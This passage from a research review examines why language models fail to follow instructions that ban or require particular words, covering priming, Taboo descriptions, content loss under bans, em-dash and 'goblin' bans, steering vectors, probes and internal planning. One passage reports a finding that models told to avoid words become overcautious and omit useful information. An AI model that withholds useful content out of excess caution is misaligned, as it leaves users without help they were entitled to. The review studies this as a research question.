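Copying in the unbanned state changed almost nothing up to layer 17. The early layers may still process the ban, because later layers can read the instruction from other positions in the text and so make up for the change. In the late layers, copying raised the word's probability when the model had avoided the word, by 0.24 at layer 26, but lowered it when the model had used the word despite the ban, by as much as 0.15 at layer 24. In those failures, the late-layer state made the word more likely with the ban than without it.

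That result exaggerates the evidence for priming because of how Rana sampled the prompts. Rana took equal numbers from each of the five pressure levels, so only about 20% of the patched failures had a pressure of 0.8 or higher, compared with 70% of failures in the full set. The other patched failures came from lower levels, and when the model fails at low pressure, the ban has typically raised the word's probability.

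Across all 2,500 prompts, the ban raised the word's probability in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. In another 39.9% of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the word from appearing. In the remaining 32.9%, it made little difference. Naming a word in a ban therefore risks priming the model to use it, but most failures happened without measurable priming.

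The first version of the paper emphasized priming far more and attributed 87.5% of failures to it, because the model attended more to the banned word in the instruction than to "do not". Rana has since found the same pattern in 92.6% of successes and 89.6% of failures, so it can't explain why bans fail. For the current version, Rana also corrected errors in the probability calculation and the patching, and reran every experiment.

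Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, also found priming in most of nine open models, though gpt-oss-20b was an exception. They measured the banned word's probability, not whether it appeared in a written answer, and several of the models had not been trained to follow instructions.

### Describing a word without its closest associates

In the game of Taboo, a model has more freedom to avoid the obvious word. In *Don't Say It!*, models could use up to 30 words to describe the target word on each of 194 Italian cards. The prompt prohibited the card's banned words and any word with the same root. A description passed if it contained no banned words, related forms or mention of the target word.

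The experiment also enforced the ban from outside. One method masked every token that overlapped with the stem of a banned word.

| Model | Ban | Passed | Used an exact banned word | Used only a related form | Used the target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 34.0% | 52.1% | 12.3% | 1.5% |
| | In the prompt | 91.2% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| | Masking | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
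| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | None | 24.7% | 55.2% | 14.9% | 12.9% |
| | In the prompt | 72.2% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| | Masking | 82.5% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | None | 34.0% | 45.9% | 17.5% | 4.1% |
| | In the prompt | 97.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| | Masking | 92.3% | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |

With the ban in the prompt, 24.7% of gpt-oss-20b's descriptions contained a banned word or a related form when the model answered directly, compared with only 1.5% when it reasoned first. This fits the prediction that drafting helps most with words the model is likely to use.

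Some of the improvement may instead have come from a repetition penalty, which the researchers also applied when reasoning was on. This setting makes tokens less probable if they have already appeared. If the model listed the banned words while reasoning, the penalty would have made them less likely in the description that followed. A run with reasoning but no penalty would show how much the penalty contributed.

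People show a similar pattern. In the same study, human players who described a word off the cuff passed 82.1% of the time, and those who took time to write passed 97.5%. Each figure is based on only about 40 descriptions. Most of the failures involved related forms of the banned words, since even the off-the-cuff descriptions avoided the exact words 97.4% of the time.

The models also found related forms harder to avoid. The prompt reduced Gemma's use of exact banned words by 95%, but it reduced the share of descriptions with only a related form by 63%. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, the reductions were 71% and 42%. In some descriptions, the model may have replaced a banned noun with a related form, such as a verb from the same root. A checker that matches only exact words would miss these replacements.

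Masking removed the banned words entirely but caused other problems. It blocked an average of 469 tokens per card. For one card that banned the exclamation "per la miseria", it blocked 2,171 tokens, many of them unrelated to the phrase, because "per" and "la" are also everyday Italian words for "for" and "the".

A gentler method let the model write freely, checked each finished word, and went back to choose a different token whenever the word was banned. It gave similar results for Gemma and for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, but with reasoning the pass rate fell to 87.1%. Nearly all the failures under either method came from descriptions that gave away the target word. No prompt told the models to avoid that word, so these descriptions followed the instructions but were useless in the game.

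A description can also obey every rule and still be too vague for a reader to guess the target. Eight people tried to name the target from the models' descriptions. They succeeded with 24 of the 63 descriptions (38.1%) written under masking or the word-by-word check, and with 15 of the 64 (23.4%) written with the ban in the prompt. With samples this small, the gap could be due to chance. The first group may also have been easier because some of its descriptions gave away the target.

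A test with the language model Gemma as the guesser supports the same conclusion. The researchers checked whether the target was among Gemma's ten most probable answers. For descriptions Gemma had written itself, it was there 24.7% of the time with no ban, 17.5% with masking and 11.3% with the ban in the prompt. Gemma gave away the target equally rarely in all three conditions, so giveaways are less likely to explain this result. The researchers suggest that a model told to avoid certain words becomes overcautious and leaves out useful information, while a model whose words are blocked has to find a precise paraphrase. Descriptions by gpt-oss-20b did not show the same consistent loss, so the effect may not hold for models in general.

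The target word was much easier to guess from human descriptions. Other players guessed it from 95% of the off-the-cuff descriptions and 85% of the written ones, so there were still plenty of ways to describe the target without the banned words.

### What models leave out when they obey

Such bans can do much more harm in long answers. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, ranging from 7B models to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, 40 questions that call for detailed answers. They did this with and without a ban on something very common: commas, colons, semicolons, bullet points, the word "the", connectives such as "however", or one of two combinations of these. The models obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time.

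GPT-4o then compared each answer with one written without the ban and rated how thoroughly both covered the topic. The bans lowered the average rating by 17% for Mistral 7B, the least affected model, and by 48% for Qwen2.5 7B, the most affected. The rating fell by 35% for Llama 3.3 70B and by 26% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so larger models weren't always less affected. A ban on "the" lowered the rating by 24% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 51% for Qwen.

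These percentages describe ratings, but a smaller test with 10 questions and bans on commas or "the" shows that the length of the answers often fell even more. In that test, models either received the ban with the question or answered freely and then rewrote their answer to obey the ban.

| Model | Length kept when the ban came with the question | Length kept when the model wrote freely, then rewrote |
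|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Llama and Mistral could write long answers without the banned item. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models fail to plan a full answer when they see the ban at the start. But the rewriting prompt, unlike the single-step prompt, also told models to keep the answer comprehensive, so that instruction may explain part of the recovery. Qwen kept only 40% of its answer's length when rewriting without commas, which suggests that it had some difficulty writing without them.

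The shorter answers lost content as well as padding. In a sample of 192 pairs, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and looked for them in the restricted one, allowing for paraphrase. On average, it found only 49.8% of them. Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which answer was which, rated the restricted answers 17% less comprehensive for Mistral, 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and 47% for Qwen.

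The researchers attribute the drop in ratings to instruction tuning, the training that turns a model that merely continues text into one that answers requests. They think it teaches models a few standard forms of a good answer, so a ban that rules out part of a form leaves the model without a good alternative. Results from untuned versions of the same models partly support this explanation. The bans lowered ratings by 8% for untuned Llama and 11% for untuned Mistral, but raised them by 7% for untuned Qwen. However, the untuned models gave worse answers to begin with, so their ratings had less room to fall, and they may have followed the bans less closely.

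Instructions that don't ban a common word can also have this effect. When instructed to skip conversational openings such as "Certainly!", Qwen gave answers averaging 113 words, down from 448. A firm that adds such a rule to save its customers time could also lose most of the explanation in the answers.

A compliance rate doesn't measure this loss and may even rise because of it. In one example, a ban on commas cut an answer by Llama 3.1 8B from 685 tokens to 297. If a word had a probability of 0.001 at each token, that reduction alone would raise the share of answers that avoid the word from 50% to 74%.

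Rating answers one at a time can understate how much bans lower their quality. When a model judge rated Llama's answers this way, the bans seemed to lower quality by only 3.5%. When the judge compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, the loss was 23.4%.

### ChatGPT and the em dash

The best-known ban in everyday use is on the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. Many language models use it so often that readers treat it as a sign of machine writing. ChatGPT used to keep writing em dashes even when users told it not to, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*.

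OpenAI released a new model on 12 November 2025, and the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), describes it as better at following custom instructions, which are preferences that a user saves for all chats. Two days later the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when a user's custom instructions ban em dashes, as quoted in ARY News' *OpenAI finally lets users ban em dashes in ChatGPT custom instructions*. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that some users replied with examples of ChatGPT still using them. ChatGPT also used an em dash in an apology for "ruining the em dash" that OpenAI had it write.

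These reports show that the ban sometimes failed both before and after the change, but they don't show how often. Altman gave no compliance rate, and people are more likely to post a surprising failure than an answer without dashes. An apology for the em dash is also an unusual test, because the topic makes the mark more likely to appear.

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured the effect directly by asking models for essays on everyday topics. One prompt had no restrictions, another banned markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points, and a third added "Do not use em dashes". The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words:

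| Model | No restrictions | Formatting banned | Formatting and em dashes banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is the most informative case because it went from more than eight em dashes per 1,000 words to none. This shows that at least one model can fully suppress something it would otherwise write in almost every essay. GPT-5.4 also reached zero, but it used far fewer em dashes to begin with.

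GPT-4.1, an older model, used two thirds fewer em dashes under the ban than without restrictions. It still used slightly more than the average of 3.23 per 1,000 words that Freeburg found in eight published essays by human writers. If the dashes were spread at random, only about 2% of GPT-4.1's 1,000-word essays would contain none, and about 21% of DeepSeek's, so a user who wants no em dashes would usually be disappointed. A pass-or-fail checker would make the ban look almost useless, even though the dash counts show that both models responded to it.

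The samples are small, and Freeburg tested the models directly, without ChatGPT's custom instructions, so the results can't confirm Altman's statement. But naming the em dash lowered its frequency in all four models compared with the prompt that banned only formatting. If naming it also primed the models to use it, the ban's effect was stronger.

### OpenAI's ban on goblins

In April 2026, readers found an odd rule in the instructions OpenAI had published for Codex, its coding agent. As Willison (2026) quotes it, the rule begins, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals". It makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant to the user's request.

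OpenAI explained the rule on 29 April. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in its answers as in the others.

The cause was a reward used in training. To encourage a playful style, OpenAI had scored answers on how well they fitted the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The habit then spread to answers that didn't use the personality. Later models probably picked it up too, since their training data included text written by earlier ones.

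Training had made creature words too likely, so OpenAI's lasting fix was to remove the reward and filter those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI banned the words in the Codex prompt as a stopgap.

OpenAI doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in Codex with or without the rule. The episode therefore doesn't prove that models can't stop using a word, or that a firm instruction is enough to stop them, though people sometimes cite it as proof of one or the other. The 175% rise doesn't give the default rate either, because a very rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be so rare that most users would never see it, even without the rule.

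The exception for relevant creatures adds another difficulty, because searching for "goblin" doesn't show whether a mention was justified. A coding agent working on a fantasy game, for example, may need the word.

OpenAI's explanation includes a command that starts Codex without the goblin rule, for users who want it to mention goblins and other creatures. Running the same coding tasks with and without the rule would show how often Codex mentions these creatures by default and how many mentions the ban prevents.

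## What happens inside the network

A language model processes text using lists of numbers called activations. One of these lists, the residual stream, holds several thousand numbers at each position in the text, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. After the last layer, the model compares the list with a stored pattern for each token in the vocabulary and gives closer matches a higher score, called a logit.

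An instruction to include or exclude a word must leave some trace in the network's activations, or it couldn't affect the answer. Researchers look for this trace in two ways. They can change the activations and see whether the model writes something different, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a piece of information in them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

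### Steering towards and away from a word

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, changed the activations. They took ordinary requests, such as one for facts about Lionel Messi, and made a second version of each that also told the model to include a given word. They ran both versions, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and averaged the differences:

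v = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

xᵢ stands for the activations on request i without the instruction, xᵢ⁺ for the activations with it, and N for the number of requests. This method is called difference-in-means. The requests vary while the instruction stays the same, so averaging removes most of what is specific to any single request. The team then scaled v to a length of 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added the result to the residual stream at one layer, for every token. A direction used this way is called a steering vector.

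Stolfo and colleagues tested the effect of adding a vector for a keyword to Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 2B, which were small models even in 2024. They made a separate vector for each word from 20 requests that often had nothing to do with the word. The test set had 203 IFEval prompts with one keyword each, 86 requiring the word and 117 banning it. Adding the vector made both models include required words more often, whether or not the prompt also contained the instruction.

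The same method failed for bans because the vectors would have pushed the model towards the words it was supposed to avoid. The team made vectors from instructions such as "ensure the word X does not appear in the answer" and checked which tokens they would make more likely. The vector for a ban on "fish" favoured "fish", "Fish" and "marine", and the one for a ban on "Europe" favoured "Europe" and "European".

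So Stolfo and colleagues subtracted the inclusion vector instead, which worked better in their validation tests. If adding a vector raises a word's logit by 3, subtracting it lowers the logit by 3 and divides the word's odds by about 20 (e³), ignoring any changes made by later layers.

In the paper's example, a user asks for the steps for documenting something in SAP, a business software package, and bans the word "step". With only the written ban, Phi-3 began its last sentence with "By following these steps". Subtracting the inclusion vector for "step" changed this to "By following this comprehensive guide". The word had a high default rate here because the question itself contains "steps". IFEval's whole-word checker wouldn't count "steps" as a use of "step", so the published excerpt shows that steering changed the wording, but not that the unsteered answer would have failed.

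Both instructions evidently activate the word by the end of the prompt. This is not very surprising, because the comparison prompts don't contain the word, so the difference in activations includes everything that comes with mentioning it, such as its topic. Subtracting the activations for "exclude fish" from those for "include fish" would cancel most of what the two prompts share and leave what distinguishes a requirement from a ban.

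There were exceptions. The exclusion vector for "adult" favoured "youth" and "Children", and the one for "hypothesis" favoured "instead". These could be early signs of the model selecting a substitute, but two words are too few to tell.

The vectors also come only from the last token of the prompt. In a long answer, the banned word might not become a candidate until hundreds of tokens later. The model can still attend to the instruction then and lower the word's probability, but a vector from the end of the prompt may contain no sign of this. Rana's later experiments on Qwen2.5-7B used one-word answers, so the banned word would appear immediately after the prompt, if at all. In those experiments, successful bans sharply lowered the word's probability.

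This kind of steering is also poorly suited to controlling exactly how many times a word appears. Stolfo and colleagues kept its strength fixed throughout the answer, so the steering kept pushing the model towards the word after the model had used it.

### The white bear experiment

People who are told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B and repeated part of the work on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and gave the model each writing task in five versions. They measured how often the texts named the concept and how close they were to it in meaning.

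| Instruction added to "Describe an arctic environment" | Texts that name the concept | Average similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include white bear | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Do not mention white bear | 0% | 0.284 |
| Do not mention a large white arctic mammal | 0% | 0.282 |
| Do not mention flowers | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The prompts in the table are examples, and the figures are averages over all 17 concepts.

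The table's 0% failure rate for the direct ban is poor evidence that the model was better at bans, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded texts that broke the ban from their analyses of bans. The figures come from 408 texts for the requirement but only 375 for the direct ban. If all 33 missing texts named the concept, the true failure rate under the ban was about 8%, only slightly below the 10% with no instruction. By comparison, the requirement cut failures from 90% to 52%.

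The experiment tested whether a banned concept stays active inside the network. For each concept, the researchers trained probes on sentences that mention it, such as "A polar bear stood near the ice shelf", and on similar sentences that don't, including some deliberately close ones, such as one about an arctic predator near the shoreline. On text held back from training, the probes ranked a sentence with the concept above one without it 86% to 92% of the time, depending on which tokens' activations they used.

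The probes then scored the activations from the writing tasks on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the tokens associated with the concept, the average score at layer 4 was 0.88 under the ban, 0.87 under the requirement and 0.07 with neither. Most of this difference exists before the network does any processing. At layer 0, which holds only the stored pattern for each token, the average was 0.80 under both the ban and the requirement, and 0.22 with neither. This is expected because a probe that detects mentions of white bears will react to a prompt that mentions one.

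The indirect ban, which describes the animal without naming it, is a control for this problem. Averaged over layers, Llama scored 0.55 under the indirect ban, 0.77 under the requirement and 0.14 with neither, and the other two models showed the same order. So the models connect the description with the concept. But that could still come from reading the prompt, so it doesn't show that the concept stays active because the model has to avoid it.

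Readings from the last token are more informative, since they don't come from the concept's own words. At layer 3, the score was 0.67 under the ban, 0.39 with no instruction and 0.37 under the requirement. Under the ban, it fell back in deeper layers, while under the requirement it was raised throughout the middle and late layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model needs the concept briefly to interpret a ban, while a requirement keeps it relevant to what the model will write. This analysis is the closest to a direct comparison of the two instructions inside a network. But it leaves out cases where the model broke the ban and doesn't separate the requirements it met from those it missed, so it can't explain why models break bans or miss requirements.

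They also looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. On average, heads gave the concept's words slightly less attention under the ban than under the requirement. A few in the middle layers gave those words more, and one head in layer 14 raised its share by 0.068. These heads might help enforce the ban, but Rana found that strong attention to a banned word was about equally common whether the model kept or broke the ban.

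### How much the banned concept changes the text

Texts written under the direct ban were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than texts written with no instruction, by 0.012 on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0035 to 0.0211, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the effect is small (Cohen's d = 0.23), as the average difference is less than a quarter of the typical spread in the differences between pairs. Asking for the concept raised similarity by 0.120, ten times as much.

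When told not to mention self-harm, models often drifted to the related topics of crisis management and safety planning. A reader might call this good judgement, since a relevant response would still need to cover something close to the subject of the request.

Another comparison makes it less likely that naming the concept caused the drift. Texts written under a ban on white bears were less similar to white bears than texts written under a ban on flowers, by 0.0115, which is the opposite of what one would expect if naming a concept pulled the text towards it. Both comparisons are flawed, though, because the researchers removed texts that named the concept outright only from the direct-ban group. Such texts made up about a tenth of those with no instruction and an eighth of those with the unrelated ban, and they raise the similarity of both groups. Removing them from every group would give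 a fairer estimate.

In Ramnauth and Scassellati's study, requesting a concept made it more active over the network as a whole than banning it did. The ban had the stronger effect in a few attention heads and in some early-layer readings, most clearly at the last token. The researchers don't claim to have found the full white bear effect, in which a ban would make a concept more active than a request would.

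### Planning towards a word

A model can avoid a banned word at the point where it would otherwise write it, but to include a required word, it may need to shape the earlier text so that the word fits. This would be easier if the model represented the word internally before writing it.

The best-known evidence comes from rhyming poetry. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

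The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model prepared for "habit" instead, changing the words leading up to the rhyme to suit it. In 25 other poems, they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only when applied at the line break.

Suppressing a planned word in this way resembles a ban, and injecting one resembles a requirement, so a single mechanism could serve both instructions by weakening or strengthening a planned word. Unlike masking, suppression changes the sentence from the start. But the experiments changed the model's features directly and don't show that a written ban or requirement acts on the same features.

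A rhyme is also a special case because it must come at the end of the next line, while a required word can usually go anywhere. The instruction to include a word also remains available to the model at every step, so the model may not need to store a plan. Even for rhymes, the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

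Later work on more models had mixed results. *What's the plan?* introduced simpler tests and showed that steering could change the rhyme in many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and it worked better in larger models. But when they copied activations from one run into another, the rhyme information at the line break had a detectable effect only in Gemma 3 27B.

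*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a representation counts as a plan only if it helps cause both the planned word and the earlier text that makes the word possible. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. When the next noun will be "accountant", features for that word make the model write "an" instead of "a", and removing them changes the output. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

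If models mostly plan a word or two ahead, they should do well with required words that suit the topic, because the text will often reach a place where those words fit anyway. An unrelated word would be harder, since the model would have to steer the text towards it much earlier. Rare words would then be difficult to include because of both their low default rate and the model's short planning distance. A model that reasons before answering could avoid this problem by drafting a sentence for the word, but the rhyming experiments didn't test that.

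### Keeping a tally

To use a word a required number of times, a model also has to track how often it has already used it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found an internal counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although it counts characters rather than uses of a word. Much training text has lines of limited width, so the next token is sometimes a line break. To predict these breaks well, the model has to track the current line's length and the maximum length, and determine whether the next word will fit.

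In one example, each line is limited to 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model starts a new line. Researchers traced this calculation through the network. Early layers add up the lengths of the tokens, attention heads compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the planned word.

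The model stores the character count across ten features that respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, rather than as one number that grows. Together the features trace a curve through six dimensions of the residual stream, and the position on the curve gives the count. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average for a different count, the model changed its decision about the line break. Removing the dimensions that hold the count had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. The model therefore uses this count, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

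A counter for "use *cat* exactly three times" could work in much the same way, by comparing a running total with a target, but it would have to be more exact. Probes reading the character count after the first layer were typically off by about five characters. An error that size matters little in a long line, but it would make the count useless for tracking three uses of a word. Small counts may well be more precise, since the features respond to wider ranges of counts as the count rises.

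Training also gives models far more practice with line breaks than with exact keyword counts. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracks how a counter formed in a small model trained to predict line breaks. Early in training, removing the relevant dimensions made no difference. The counter took shape as the predictions became accurate, and removing it then did increasing damage. Training on exact keyword counts might produce a similar counter for words, but neither study tested this.

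A model could also have the right count and fail to use it. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small Llama and Qwen models a list with the word "apple" ten times and asked how often it appeared. Three gave a wrong number. The smallest Llama model answered 8, although a probe could read the correct count almost perfectly from its activations. Venkatesh traced the 8 to the feed-forward part of one late layer, and switching off that part changed the answer.

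However, the probe could simply have been reading the length of the list. Venkatesh trained it on lists of 3 to 15 identical words, where the number of apples always equals the length. Another test gives some reason to suspect this explanation. When the list had nine apples and one "banana", Qwen2.5 3B answered 10, the total number of words. A probe trained on mixed lists could separate the two quantities.

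These models, like those in Ait Hou and colleagues' experiments, counted the items in a finished list rather than keeping a running count as they wrote.

### Predicting success before the answer begins

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, tested whether a model's activations predict if it will comply. They trained probes on activations from before the answer began, using small open models and several types of IFEval instruction. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored about 0.7 to 0.9 on tasks they hadn't seen, but close to 0.5 on types of instruction they hadn't seen.

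The probes therefore hadn't found a general signal of compliance. A signal that predicts whether a model will avoid a banned word may not predict whether it will include a required one. This would make sense if models fail at the two instructions for different reasons, but each probe could also have learned surface details of one type of prompt. Heo and colleagues found that the direction associated with success was more closely related to a prompt's phrasing than to the difficulty of the task or instruction.

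Their models also showed the reverse of the usual asymmetry. Depending on the model, they obeyed bans in only 19% to 36% of answers, but included required words in 79% to 94% and met required counts in 86% to 100%. The banned words suited the topics, so the models would probably have used them often without a ban. A probe could therefore predict broken bans just by detecting that the topic strongly suggests the word, which would reveal little about how the model processes the ban.

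A probe's score means more when compared with that of a simpler predictor. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which tested Llama 3.1 8B on conflicting instructions, reports a score of 0.97 for its best probe. A predictor that used only surface features of the prompts scored 17 points lower, so those features could account for much of the result. The paper also notes that a probe should be expected to do well, because a model's internal state must differ when it produces different outcomes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which also predicts success from activations before the answer, uses an even simpler predictor for comparison, based only on the number of words in the prompt.

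Even a sound probe may not be accurate enough to predict when a firm's legal phrase will be missing. A companion study, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that internal activations improved estimates of whether a model had followed an instruction, but that the estimates remained inadequate in complex cases. Existing methods had particular trouble with subtle errors.

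None of these studies compares successful and failed answers both when a word is banned and when the same word is required. Such a test would need words that appear in about half of answers without either instruction, so that a model could fail either one reasonably often. Researchers could then copy activations from successful runs into failed ones and see whether copying at the same layers and positions corrects both kinds of failure.

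## Do the failures show a gap between concept and word?

Jayakumar and colleagues interpret their Indic results as a sign that models understand a concept well enough to suppress it but struggle to produce its exact word. Under this hypothesis, a model that correctly represents both the concept and the instruction could obey a ban by avoiding the concept, but it couldn't reliably produce a required word.

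This idea combines three claims that need different evidence. The model may fail to retrieve the word. It may retrieve the word and interpret the instruction correctly, but not act on it. Or it may follow the instruction at first and stop following it as the answer gets longer.

### Finding a word that the prompt doesn't supply

Trouble retrieving the word is a poor explanation for failures in these tests because the prompt contains the word, so a model told to include "sleep" only has to copy it. Under the negative wordings in the WISE experiments, GPT-4o mini usually failed with keywords that it had included under the positive wording.

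Models have trouble finding a word when the prompt only describes it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open Qwen and Llama models 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word matching each definition. They paraphrased the dictionary definitions so that models couldn't answer by recalling an entry, and removed proper nouns and definitions that gave away part of the answer.

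Each model had 21 attempts per word, one using its most probable tokens and 20 using random sampling. The researchers counted a failure only if no attempt gave an acceptable answer. A model that produces a word in 10% of random attempts would still miss it in all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9^20), so a failure shows that the model has difficulty producing the word, not that it lacks the word.

The models then had to pick the word from four options, shown in four different orders. A word counted as recognised if the model chose it at least three times, and as unrecognised if the model chose it at most once. For words the models had failed to name, the researchers ran 20 more attempts with no hint, with the correct first letter (or first character in Chinese), and with a wrong one.

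| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Words a model never named in 21 attempts | 15–29% | 57–72% |
| Recognised failures per unrecognised failure | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| Failures recovered with no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Failures recovered with the correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Failures recovered with a wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

One definition described the belief that a country should conduct its foreign relations without involving others. Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but picked "unilateralism" from the four options in every order. When told that the word began with "u", it wrote "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts.

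Recognising a word is weak evidence that a model knows it, since the model can pick whichever option fits the definition best. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, models chose the replacement in 28% to 41% of cases. They also gave four of the models a stricter test, which had harder options and required the model to define the word when shown it. The ratio of recognised to unrecognised failures fell from 10.0 to 3.9 in English and from 4.3 to 1.7 in Chinese. By the strictest count, it was 1.7 in English and 0.65 in Chinese, so whether recognised failures outnumber unrecognised ones in Chinese depends on how strict the test is.

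The first-letter test is better evidence because it gives models no options to choose from. The correct letter raised recovery by 50.5 percentage points even on 330 English failures where most human annotators agreed that only one word fitted the definition. This makes it less likely that the letter merely identifies which of several suitable words the researchers want. Models given the letter invented a word in only 1 of 3,196 cases. It is unclear whether they retrieve a stored word or search for any real word that fits both the definition and the letter.

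There can be a gap between concept and word, but an instruction that includes the required word should close it. If giving one letter corrects most of the English failures, giving the whole word should correct at least as many.

The gap between concept and word can't explain the reported asymmetry, because the benchmarks that report it name their keywords. The gap could produce the same asymmetry if a prompt described its target without naming it. Qwen would write "isolationism" instead of the word for that belief about foreign relations, which would satisfy an instruction to avoid the word but not an instruction to use it.

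### When a supplied word conflicts with habit

A model can be given a word in the prompt and still use a more familiar one instead. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) tested this on nine models in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, using 150 Mandarin nouns. They gave each noun a false English meaning, such as "apple" for the Mandarin word meaning "programmer", and asked the models to translate sentences containing it.

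The models used only the supplied meaning in 75.1% of translations and only the familiar one in 19.0%. They used the supplied meaning 85.9% of the time when it suited the sentence, such as one about ripeness, but 64.3% of the time when the familiar meaning fit better. They also used it less often for common Mandarin nouns (70.9%) than for rare ones (79.0%), probably because they had stronger habits for translating the common ones.

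These results are consistent with the supplied word competing with the one the model would normally write. All nine models can presumably write "apple", but in a sentence about someone's job they have to write it where they would normally write "programmer". A required word that suits its task badly faces similar competition, although an essay usually lets the writer choose where to put the word, whereas a translation fixes its position.

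In the same experiment, models told to use the new meaning even if it conflicted with standard Mandarin did so in 84.5% of translations. When told to ignore new rules, they still used it in 59.7%, and seven of the nine models used it more than half the time. They followed the instruction to use the new meaning much more reliably than the instruction to ignore it, the reverse of the usual asymmetry.

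The comparison isn't exact, because ignoring a definition differs from avoiding a word. The "ignore" prompt was also somewhat unclear, because it told the model to ignore "any newly created lexical rule" and then gave the definition without identifying it as the rule to ignore.

Reasoning before the answer helped only one of the three models tested with it. GPT-5.5 went from using the supplied meaning in 29.1% of "ignore" cases to never using it. The two Qwen3 models instead began using the supplied meaning almost every time, whatever the instruction.

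### Understanding an instruction without following it

The second claim is that a model understands the instruction and knows the word but doesn't follow the instruction. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) found some signs of this in a benchmark of requests with several conditions. Asked for three Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world, GPT-4o listed Ferdinand Magellan and noted that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Models often acknowledged such a mismatch and gave the wrong answer anyway, especially when that answer was famous.

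This is a qualitative finding about questions of fact, from models released in 2024 or earlier. It also has explanations other than a gap between concept and word. GPT-4o may have failed to retrieve a third explorer who met the conditions. In the published example, the remark about Portugal also comes after Magellan's name, when the model could no longer change it, so the model may have detected the problem only after writing the name.

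Kruthof (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs that set firm limits and banned certain approaches. Over six turns, a simulated user pushed them to make each proposal more novel and add to it. To test recall, Kruthof asked the model to restate the brief after each of the first five turns, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question wouldn't remind the model writing the proposal.

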